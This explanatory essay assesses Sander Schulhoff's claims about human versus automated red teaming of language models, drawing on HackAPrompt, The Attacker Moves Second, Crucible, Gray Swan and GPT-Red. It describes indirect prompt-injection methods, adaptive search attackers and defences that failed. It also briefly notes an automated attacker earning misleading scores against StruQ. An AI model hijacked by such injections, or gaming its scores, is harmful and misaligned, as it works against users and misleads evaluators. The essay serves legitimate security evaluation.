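# Sander Schulhoff on human and automated red teaming of AI models

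## Kinds of robustness test and the case against fixed attack sets

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it to learn whether a user can get dangerous instructions out of a model, or whether a planted message can make it leak private data. In human red teaming, people write and revise the attacks. In automated red teaming, a program does this, usually another language model. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses an in-house attacker called GPT-Red on its own models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan offers people $300,000 in prizes for breaking models from the leading companies. Researchers call a model robust to the extent that it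 withstands such attacks, but they disagree about how to measure robustness.

Sander Schulhoff is a prominent voice in that disagreement. According to a speaker biography, AI Engineer's *Sander Schulhoff*, he studied computer science at the University of Maryland and in December 2022 co-founded Learn Prompting, a guide to writing instructions for language models. In 2023 he organised HackAPrompt, a public contest in attacking language models, and the paper on it won a Best Theme Paper award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. He now runs HackAPrompt as a company that sells red-teaming engagements and courses, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He makes his case most fully in the essay *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, where he argues that the usual tests of AI defences make weak products look strong.

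### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and guardrails

A prompt is the text that a model receives. A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets a model to do what its developer forbids. If a developer has trained a chatbot never to swear and a user talks it into swearing, the user has jailbroken it.

A prompt injection is an attack that uses text to make a model follow the attacker instead of the developer or user it works for. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) describes a website that asks visitors about their personality and passes the answer to a model with an instruction to recommend a book. A visitor carries out a prompt injection by typing in a competing instruction that gets the model to write a poem instead.

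A guardrail is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. The bookseller could place one in front of the recommender to block any message that does not describe a person.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attack works. A scenario is one combination of model, defence, user task and attacker's goal. In *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, a podcast interview with Lenny Rachitsky, Schulhoff says that if someone throws a hundred attacks at a system and one gets through, the rate is 1%. That is the rate per attempt, and the rate per scenario may be far higher because an attacker can try the same scenario many times.

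Researchers do not agree on where jailbreaking ends and prompt injection begins. Schulhoff calls an attack prompt injection if it diverts a model from a task set by a developer's prompt, and jailbreaking if only a user and a model are involved. He used to treat jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, but changed his mind after a discussion on X that included Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2024) has complained that people keep using the term when they mean jailbreaking.

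Many other researchers distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by who the attacker is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which Schulhoff co-wrote, calls an attack a jailbreak when the user works against the model's designer, and a prompt injection when a bad actor works against the user. The visitor to the book website is a prompt injector by Schulhoff's test but looks more like a jailbreaker by this one. A reported figure for "prompt injection" may therefore refer to users typing into a box or to hostile text hidden in somebody's email.

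### Three ways to test a model

The test that takes the fewest resources is a fixed attack set, also called a static benchmark, which is a list of attacks written in advance and run unchanged against every model. The tester counts how many succeed. Anyone can repeat the test and compare models on the same attacks.

An automated adaptive attacker is a program that proposes attacks, scores the target's responses, and uses the scores to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues describe versions that derive new attacks from the more successful old ones, and versions that retrain the attacking model as the scores come in.

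A human attacker goes through the same cycle but uses judgement instead of a scoring rule. People notice that the wording of a refusal has changed, guess why, and try a different kind of attack.

"Adaptive" and "automated" are separate properties, although people often confuse them. A script that sends a fixed attack set is automated but does not adapt, and neither does a person who pastes in old jailbreaks from a website.

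Nasr and colleagues use "adaptive" more strictly still. They complain that researchers who run attack programs tend to reuse a generic one from earlier work without adjusting it to the defence under test. One such program, GCG, tunes a string of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) over 500 rounds. It makes 512 queries (attempts sent to the target) per round, or 256,000 in total, and uses the results of each round to guide the next. In their view, even this evaluation is not adaptive if nobody has thought about how the particular defence works. Knowing that researchers ran an automated red team is therefore not enough to judge how hard the test was.

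### The 2023 HackAPrompt contest

Schulhoff's argument grew out of his first contest, which ran in May and June 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. The organisers wrote ten challenges modelled on real applications, including a translation bot, a search engine and a writing assistant. Each was a developer's prompt with a gap that contestants filled with their own text, subject to filters on the harder challenges. Contestants chose to attack GPT-3, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) or the openly available FlanT5-XXL. To win a challenge, they had to make the model output one exact, harmless phrase or reveal a secret key in its prompt. The organisers chose these goals because a program could check them and success would produce nothing dangerous.

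More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries took part, alone or in teams of up to four, for prizes worth $37,500. A successful prompt of *t* tokens on a challenge of difficulty *d* (from 1 to 10) earned *d* × (10,000 − *t*) points, and twice that against ChatGPT, which had been the hardest target in trials. For example, a successful 500-token prompt against ChatGPT at difficulty 3 earned 2 × 3 × 9,500 = 57,000 points. Shorter prompts scored higher, and the leading teams spent much of their time shortening attacks that already worked.

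The organisers had followed best practice at the time and believed their prompts were robust. Contestants beat nine of the ten challenges within a few days. Nobody beat the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution. Several of the developer's prompts contained instructions to resist manipulation, and Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that such defences do not work. They sorted the attacks they saw into 29 techniques.

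The contest produced just over 600,000 prompts, in two collections with very different success rates per attempt:

| Collection | Prompts | Successful | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground, where contestants tried things out | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| Submissions to the leaderboard | 41,596 | 34,641 | 83.2% |

The three models differed little in the playground, at 8% for FlanT5-XXL and 7% for each of the others. The gap between the collections arose because people experimented in the playground and mostly submitted what had worked.

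The organisers also tested prompts that had succeeded against one model on other models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which had not been in the contest. Some of them worked, though prompts written for GPT-3 did better against GPT-4 than those written for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT prompts did poorly even against a later version of ChatGPT, probably because OpenAI had been working to block them. At least 6,000 prompts in the data work only some of the time.

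The contest shows that a crowd of motivated people could defeat every defended prompt that was plausibly beatable, on three models that are now long out of date. It cannot show that people do better than programs, because no automated attacker took part. The top three teams also used some automation themselves. The winning team worked almost entirely by hand and used a script at the end to shorten one prompt. The runners-up built their own testing software, tried word combinations by brute force, and sent 22,000 prompts to FlanT5-XXL. The third-placed team automated the laborious part of the ninth challenge so it could concentrate on the creative part.

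### The argument against fixed sets

Schulhoff mainly criticizes security vendors that test their guardrails on a list of known attacks and announce that they block 99% of them. The prompts on such a list were written to beat other models, so a guardrail that stops them has passed a test designed for something else. The HackAPrompt reruns partly support him. Old attacks still work to some extent against new models, but their effectiveness declines unpredictably, and it declines fastest where a developer has seen the attacks and responded. A low success rate on an old list may show only that someone patched against those particular attacks.

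He adds that real attackers adapt. Unlike a fixed list of attacks, a person can change approach after a refusal. Nasr and colleagues recount that image-recognition researchers learned this years earlier, when defences trained against a fixed collection of doctored images failed as soon as attackers made new ones to defeat them. The same paper tested twelve published defences for language models. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

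Schulhoff says that the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 is one followed by a million zeros, and that any of them could be an attack. His figure is about right. A model that distinguishes 200,000 tokens and accepts 190,000 at a time has 200,000^190,000 possible inputs of that length, or roughly one followed by 1,007,000 zeros. Testing them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Even if a guardrail stops 99% of attacks, he says in *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, the remaining 1% is "basically infinite", and the number of attacks that vendors test to arrive at their 99% is "not statistically significant".

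This last step is wrong. The error of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, unless the sample is a sizeable part of it. For a success rate *p* estimated from *n* random prompts, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). If 10 of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts succeed, the estimate is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. These figures would be practically the same whether there were a million possible prompts or one followed by a million zeros.

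Another reason the size of the space is irrelevant is that nearly all of those possible prompts are gibberish that no attacker would send and that would achieve nothing. Almost any model would look perfect if tested on a truly random sample of them. A buyer needs to know how the system performs against the prompts that attackers will actually send.

A much better objection, already half present in Schulhoff's complaint about old prompts, is that the test prompts are not a random sample of what attackers will send. Statistical formulas cannot correct this, and neither can a longer list of prompts from the same source. In his own contest, for example, the same people attacked the same models on the same challenges, but the success rate was 7.7% for one set of prompts and 83.2% for another, and a vendor could build an honest-looking test from either set.

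Long lists of attacks may also contain fewer distinct attacks than their length suggests. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported on research in which training on more attacks left AI agents, models that can take actions for a user, easier to hijack. Zorz cautioned that a large collection may be one attack repeated many times. If 1,000 prompts are rewordings of 20 ideas, the effective sample size for judging how a model will handle a new idea is closer to 20 than to 1,000. The HackAPrompt data has some of this problem. Schulhoff and colleagues found that contestants entered the same text repeatedly, and the scoring rule encouraged near-copies.

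### Why a 1% success rate can be high

The other strong objection is that attackers retry. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, 1% per attempt | Chance of at least one success, 0.1% per attempt |
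|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of success. A defence that blocks 99.9% of attempts instead of 99% therefore forces the attacker to make ten times as many. This helps much more against someone typing by hand than against a program that can easily send thousands of queries. The vendor's 99% figure may be accurate even if the defence offers little protection against a persistent attacker.

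The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Real attacks violate this assumption, so the true chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Sending one failed prompt 300 times to a model that always answers the same way achieves nothing. A 1% rate might also mean that one scenario in a hundred is highly vulnerable and the others are secure, in which case retrying helps only in the vulnerable one. But an adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so *p* rises as the attempts go on. The defender can also respond, for instance by suspending accounts after repeated flagged messages, which reduces *n*. Nobody can tell from a fixed-set score alone which of these effects will dominate, so someone has to attack the system repeatedly and count the successes.

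### What fixed sets are still good for

Schulhoff would like the AI labs to stop using fixed sets in their security reporting, but the objections above do not require that. A fixed set is a good way to catch regressions. If last month's version of a model blocked 990 of 1,000 known attacks and this month's blocks 940, something has gone wrong, and the developer learns this within minutes and at little cost. The comparison works because the list has not changed, but it needs repeated runs, since some attacks succeed only occasionally.

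Old attacks still circulate, and many people will try one they found online. Nasr and colleagues, who are as critical of fixed sets as Schulhoff is, grant that detectors have practical value against such unsophisticated attackers, and a fixed set is a reasonable measure of that value. Bad results on a fixed set are more trustworthy than good ones, because a model that falls to a well-known attack has a weakness its developer can examine, while one that resists the whole list may be robust or may have faced only attacks its developer had already seen.

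## The 2025 study that set people against an automated attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues had people and programs attack some of the same defended systems. Schulhoff's claim that people still find what programs miss rests mainly on this study. The authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. Schulhoff and Michael Ilie, a colleague at Learn Prompting, ran the human part, and Chawin Sitawarin of Google DeepMind built the program the paper compares with people. The paper came out in October 2025, and the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, accepted it for 2026. The figures below come from the October 2025 version.

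### How the attackers work

All the attackers in the study, human and automated, repeat four steps. They propose an attack, score the target's response, select the most promising attempts so far, and update their approach.

The authors used GCG, the program that tunes a string of tokens, against only one defence. Against several others, they trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The attacker read the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence, then made five attempts per session, receiving the target's response and a score after each. The authors ran 32 sessions per test case and used the scores to retrain the attacker. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacker failed completely at first, then found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly refined them.

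The program in the human comparison is a search attacker, which improves its attacks without retraining any model. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a selection of past attempts and writes eight new ones. The program tries them on the target, and another model rates each result from 1 to 10. With only a record of success or failure, the program would have no sign of progress, and its search would be little better than guessing. It stores its best attempts in separate groups by length and variety to preserve several different ideas. It stops after 800 queries.

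Automated scores can be misleading, as the authors acknowledge. Against a defence called StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker found a way to earn high scores that were not evidence of whether the defence worked. A person therefore has to read an automated attacker's output before trusting its success rate.

### Fixed and adaptive results for the same defences

Most of the comparisons use AgentDojo, a test environment in which an AI agent carries out office and travel tasks with tools such as email and a calendar. The attacker's text sits in something the agent reads, such as a calendar entry. Each test pairs a user's task with one the attacker wants done, for example sending an email to a stranger. AgentDojo comes with fixed attacks, and several developers had used them to show that their defences worked.

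MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist planted instructions. They reported that the fixed attacks succeeded in 2% of cases. The search attacker succeeded in 96%. Nasr and colleagues also ran a fixed attack on the 80 task pairs they had chosen, and it succeeded in 5%, so the choice of task pairs explains little of the gap.

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. The headline contrast for this defence is about 1% against fixed attacks and over 95% against adaptive ones, but the results vary by model:

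| Model | Fixed attack, with Spotlighting | Search attacker, with Spotlighting | Search attacker, without Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 75% |

*Share of 80 task pairs on which the attack worked.*

The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted the fixed attack. On Gemini and Llama, the fixed attack worked on more than a quarter of the task pairs. The authors conclude that defences which only change the prompt, such as Spotlighting, gave no more protection than having no defence. But on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attacker's success from 75% to 47%, a drop that chance would not easily produce with 80 task pairs. The authors expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test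 this.

Detectors, the paper's term for guardrails, did somewhat better in one case. PIGuard, placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reduced the search attacker's success rate to 71%. But it also blocked harmless text, so the share of users' tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

Knowing how a defence works also helps an attacker. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time on a different request and looks for tool calls that should not recur. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search attacker succeeded on 76% of task pairs when it knew nothing about the defence, and on 95% when it had full details.

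The authors left out a family of defences, including a system called CaMeL, that make the agent settle its plan before it reads any outside text. Most of the attacks in the study could not have worked against these defences. The authors object that such defences suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful, but the study's results still do not apply to them.

### The contest

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the human half of the study. The contest had 40 challenges built on AgentDojo, covering ten models. Contestants typed text into a web page, and the system planted it where the agent would read it. They could then see the agent's reasoning, its use of tools, and a program's verdict on whether the attack had worked. Human judges settled appeals when the verdict was wrong.

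The organisers hid each model behind a pseudonym and did not tell contestants whether any defences were present, or which ones. The search attacker had more information. When it faced a detector, it received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt.

As in 2023, the organisers rewarded short attacks. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so a 60-token attack scored 4,940. Whoever held the shortest successful attack on a challenge at the end won $200, and the top scorer overall won $8,000. Contestants therefore had a reason to keep submitting attacks on a challenge after one had succeeded.

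For each defence, the organisers chose a single pair of tasks and ran it on several models, with and without the defence. The design was clean, but people tested each defence on very few tasks.

### A crowd, three individuals and one search run

The contest and the search attacker had 29 scenarios in common, and the authors compared them on these:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
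| All contestants taken together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search attacker, one run of up to 800 queries | 69% |
| The other two individuals who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The study's best evidence for Schulhoff's view is that the search attacker broke 20 scenarios and missed nine, and people broke all nine of those. A lab that had relied on this run alone would have passed nine systems that somebody could hijack.

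The study is weaker evidence that a person is a better attacker than a program. In the crowd's 100% success rate, a scenario counts as broken if any contestant broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one. With that many people, somebody would probably succeed even if each had only a 1% chance. The search attacker had only one run at each scenario. Nasr and colleagues say that its results varied greatly between runs and that it would probably do much better with several independent runs.

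Restarts might not have required more queries. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so 800 queries would have covered four runs of 200. If one such run has a 30% chance of succeeding against a hard scenario, the chance that at least one of four independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. The 30% is only an illustration, since the researchers did not measure how often a second run succeeds where the first has failed.

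The paper also describes people as more efficient with queries, because the best contestant needed as few as 50. That figure seems to count only one person's queries. If 300 people send 50 queries each, the target receives 15,000, nearly 19 times the program's limit. This total would matter to a company that pays for each query or suspends accounts after repeated attacks.

Comparing the program with individuals avoids the problem of numbers, but the comparison includes only three people. The best of them broke about 22 scenarios, two more than the program. With 29 scenarios, the standard error of the program's 69% is √(0.69 × 0.31/29), or about 9 percentage points, so a lead of two could easily be luck. The authors also picked the best of the three after seeing the results, which favors the human side. The scenarios were not fully independent, because many shared the same pair of tasks and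 differed only in the model, and an attack that hijacks one model often has a fair chance against another.

Some conditions put people at a disadvantage. They had less information than the program, and they did not put the same effort into every scenario. Somebody who gave up on a scenario after three attempts counted as failing it, while the program kept going. The authors say the comparison would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each scenario.

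The authors looked quickly through the search attacker's output and saw no strategy that was completely new to the research literature or the internet. This fits Schulhoff's belief that people are more inventive, but the authors do not report checking the contestants' attacks in the same way, so the study cannot show that people were any more original.

### Why success rates per submission mislead

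The contest tables also give the share of submissions that succeeded, and here some of the results look absurd:

| Defence | Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| PromptGuard | Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| Protect AI detector | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
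| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |

*Share of contestants' submissions that succeeded.*

The tables contain 30 such pairs. The rate was higher with the defence in 17 of them, lower in ten and the same in three. A detector such as PromptGuard can only block text, so it can hardly help an attack succeed, even though these figures, taken literally, would mean that most of the defences do.

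The more likely explanation is that different people submitted different attacks. If one contestant breaks a system on the 20th attempt and stops, the success rate is 5%. If another breaks an equally difficult system on the 20th attempt and then submits 80 shorter versions, of which 60 work, the rate is 61%. The prize for short attacks encouraged this. Because the tasks were the same, contestants could also reuse attacks that had worked on the undefended system against the defended one. The paper does not report how much either habit contributed.

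Nasr and colleagues also warn of the opposite distortion. Beginners and people who repeatedly submit the same text can lower the average and make a system look safer than it is. For all these reasons, the low rates with MELON are only weak evidence that it protected anything, and contestants still produced 69 successful attacks against it.

### The entries that read 0.0%

According to the paper, contestants beat every challenge, but five entries in its contest tables are 0.0%. One is for Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON. The other four are for GPT-5 on a travel task at two reasoning settings, each with and without the Protect AI detector.

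This may be because the study used two definitions of success. An attack scored in the contest only if it got the attacker's task done while the agent also completed the user's task. The main results count the attacker's task alone, for both the crowd and the programs. An attack that hijacked the agent but left the user's task unfinished would therefore count towards the crowd's 100% but earn no points in the contest. If the contest tables follow the contest's rule, the zeros and the 100% can both be right. The paper says only that the tables count submissions "adjudicated as successful", which suggests the contest's rule but does not confirm it.

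Rounding is another possibility, because one success in more than 2,000 submissions would also appear as 0.0%. It is also unclear which entries the claim covers. The tables list 60 combinations of model and defence, including the undefended ones, but the paper refers to 40 challenges and does not explain the difference. In any case, the GPT-5 entries are not evidence that the Protect AI detector works, since the rate was also 0.0% without it.

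### What Schulhoff said on the podcast

Schulhoff summarised the study in December 2025, in *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*. He said that people broke all the defences "in maybe like 10 to 30 attempts", and that automated systems needed a couple of orders of magnitude more and succeeded in perhaps 90% of situations. These numbers differ from the paper's in several ways. He was speaking off the cuff and hedged them, but listeners are likely to repeat them.

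People did not face all the defences. The study covered twelve, and the authors attacked four of these with programs only.

The paper does not give a figure of 10 to 30 attempts. A skilled contestant may well have needed so few on an easy challenge, but some challenges were far harder. For example, 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini at its medium reasoning setting with a defence that repeats the user's request after the outside text. Allowing for rounding, that is at most one success in 400.

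The paper also doesn't support a gap of a couple of orders of magnitude. Schulhoff's figure for people was 10 to 30 attempts, and a hundred times that is 1,000 to 3,000, but the search attacker never had more than 800. When it succeeded, its median number of queries to a first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. These medians leave out the scenarios where it failed, so they understate how many queries it needed, but they are close to Schulhoff's figure for people.

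Schulhoff gave the programs a higher success rate on the podcast than his own study did. The search attacker broke 69% of the scenarios that people also attacked, and averaged 83% across all 28 combinations of model and added defence on which it was tested. His 90% resembles the paper's headline figure for most of the twelve defences, but that figure includes attacks on defences that people never faced. His podcast account therefore overstates how fast people were compared with the paper, and understates the gap between what people and programs could break.

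The paper's conclusion is more modest than the podcast summary or the 100% figure might suggest. Nasr and colleagues call attacks by human experts a "valuable complement" to automated ones and say that, at least for now, developers cannot rely on automation alone to expose every weakness.

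## Evidence from other contests and newer automated attackers

The clearest result against Schulhoff comes from Crucible, a free website run by the company Dreadnode, where people practise attacking language models. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 400 days of its logs, covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. In many challenges, users had to get a secret string out of a protected model. They could type into a chat page or send attempts from a program they had written. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

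These are not success rates per attempt, which averaged only 2%. The researchers counted each person's work on each challenge as one case and asked whether that person ever solved it:

| Approach to a challenge | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |

The 69.5% combines the two lower rows. Mulla and colleagues also report that only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, but this seems to be a share of cases rather than users, since 347 of roughly 6,630 cases is 5.2%.

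### Why automation won on Crucible

The type of challenge explains little of the gap. Automated approaches had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. If the manual cases had been spread across the challenges in the same proportions as the automated ones, the manual rate would still have been about 48%. Two challenges that nobody solved by hand account for some of the difference. Without them, the rates are roughly 71% for automated approaches and 54% for manual ones.

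Skill and persistence are more likely explanations. The researchers did not assign people to a method, and someone who writes a program is probably more experienced and determined than the average visitor. Automated sessions had an average of 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions.

The labels add to the problem. The researchers classed sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, and used a trained classifier and two language models to label less obvious cases. So a visitor who tried five prompts and left counted as a manual failure, and someone who failed by hand and then succeeded with a script counted as an automated success.

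Mulla and colleagues think another selection effect may exaggerate automation's advantage on harder challenges. People who can solve a challenge by hand in a few minutes have no reason to automate, so automation is concentrated on the harder ones. However, this also leaves many easy successes to the manual group.

The Crucible study also addresses a different question from Schulhoff's. It compares people with and without tools, because people chose the strategy even when their programs carried it out. In the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, the program worked alone. Models working alone have done less well on the kind of puzzle used on Crucible. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites AIRTBench, a 2025 benchmark of 70 challenges, on which the best model solved 61%.

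Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken by the crowd if any participant broke it. By that standard, manual users solved 28 of Crucible's 30 challenges and automated users solved 29, with about a twentieth as many cases. Each group solved at least one challenge that the other missed.

### The 2026 study of indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the prompt in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Gray Swan ran a three-week public contest in these attacks in late 2025, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*.

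Contestants competed for $40,000 in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. The contestants saw the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to trigger. In most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The organisers hid the models' names and asked vendors to switch off their guardrails, so the results reflect the models alone.

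The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. Rates varied widely by model:

| Model | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

Even the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 understates how vulnerable it was, because contestants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that count towards the results. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model accumulated fairly steadily, so there was no sign that contestants were running out of attacks.

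The organisers then turned the attacks into a reusable benchmark. They took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against every model in the contest and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5, so a benchmark built from attacks on weak models would be a poor test of strong ones.

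To slow the benchmark's ageing, Gray Swan keeps most of the attack texts private, tests models on request and plans new contests every quarter. But the benchmark is still a fixed set of attacks, and it became outdated quickly. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, reran human attacks from the contest on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and all of them failed. On an internal copy of the same contest, OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts. This is good evidence for Schulhoff's complaint about old attacks, although a program rather than a person found the remaining failures.

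The contest included no automated attackers, so it cannot show that a program would have missed anything people found. It also cannot show how many failures everyone missed. One working attack does prove that a failure exists, and the rates allow a rough comparison of models, since most faced between 130 and 160 different attackers.

### Whether a lab's program has found what its testers missed

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI says that its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning to hijack the agent in its web browser. The attacker tests each idea on a simulated copy of the agent and uses the response to revise the attack before submitting it. OpenAI does not say how many people took part in the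 human campaign or how long it lasted, so the claim is hard to weigh. The attacker also had an advantage over outsiders because it could read the agent's hidden reasoning.

GPT-Red is a later and stronger attacker. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind.

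OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red directly with people on the copy of the Gray Swan contest. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. By contrast, the crowd beat the program in the 29-scenario comparison. Milad Nasr, who led the earlier study, is also an author of the GPT-Red paper.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the human figure probably understates what the crowd could do. The announcement describes that figure as a share of scenarios, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison in terms of average attack success rates. An average over individual attacks can be far below the share of scenarios that somebody broke, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. GPT-5.1 also joined the contest late and received fewer attempts than any other model. GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's own models, though not on these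 scenarios.

GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human rate when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target first.

Wallace and colleagues add that their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would not. The agent's task, the attacker's goal and the place where the attack would go were already set in every scenario, so the comparison did not test whether people or GPT-Red would be better at coming up with scenarios.

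Claims that automated attackers have found new attacks also need care. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that outside researchers found it independently. Gray Swan's contestants also used a strategy of the same name, which had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

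### As attackers and targets become more capable

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models, using jailbreaks that imitate human methods. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If this holds for people too, human red teaming will become less productive as models overtake the people attacking them. The study did not test that prediction, because all its attackers were models.

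Capability alone does not make a model robust, and the developer's training methods seem to matter more. Among the 13 models in the Gray Swan contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success rate (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

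Results from OpenAI's recent models fit that explanation. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had trained these models on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red had a 0.05% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol with direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation instead of in outside material. GPT-5.6 did much worse on attacks and scenarios that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training, some of which they had picked for their strength. It resisted between just over half and 89% of these, depending on the test.

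### Six thousand failed attempts

In early 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address and a file of secrets, and invited readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News to make it leak the secrets. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of security rules. In June, Willison (2026) reported in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that all of the roughly 6,000 attempts had failed.

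Those attempts were neither independent nor as good as a serious attacker's. If they had been both, they would put the success rate per attempt below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), written after the first 4,000 emails, the organiser explains that most of the attacks he saw were one-shot attempts and that the assistant did not answer every email, so people had little chance to learn from a refusal and adapt. The assistant also began to skip emails as likely attacks, and after about 500 emails it noted in its memory that this was probably a security exercise, a warning that an assistant handling ordinary mail would not have.

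The challenge also tested only one scenario. Gray Swan's contestants, who had more feedback and more practice, failed to break Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37 scenarios, so a single unbroken scenario is not very surprising. Willison takes the result as a sign that the labs' training is making these attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

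### Many attacks, few ideas

The number of successful attacks can be as misleading as the number of failed ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the research that Zorz reported in November, concerns two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model, PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar kinds of attack. The most effective of these hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

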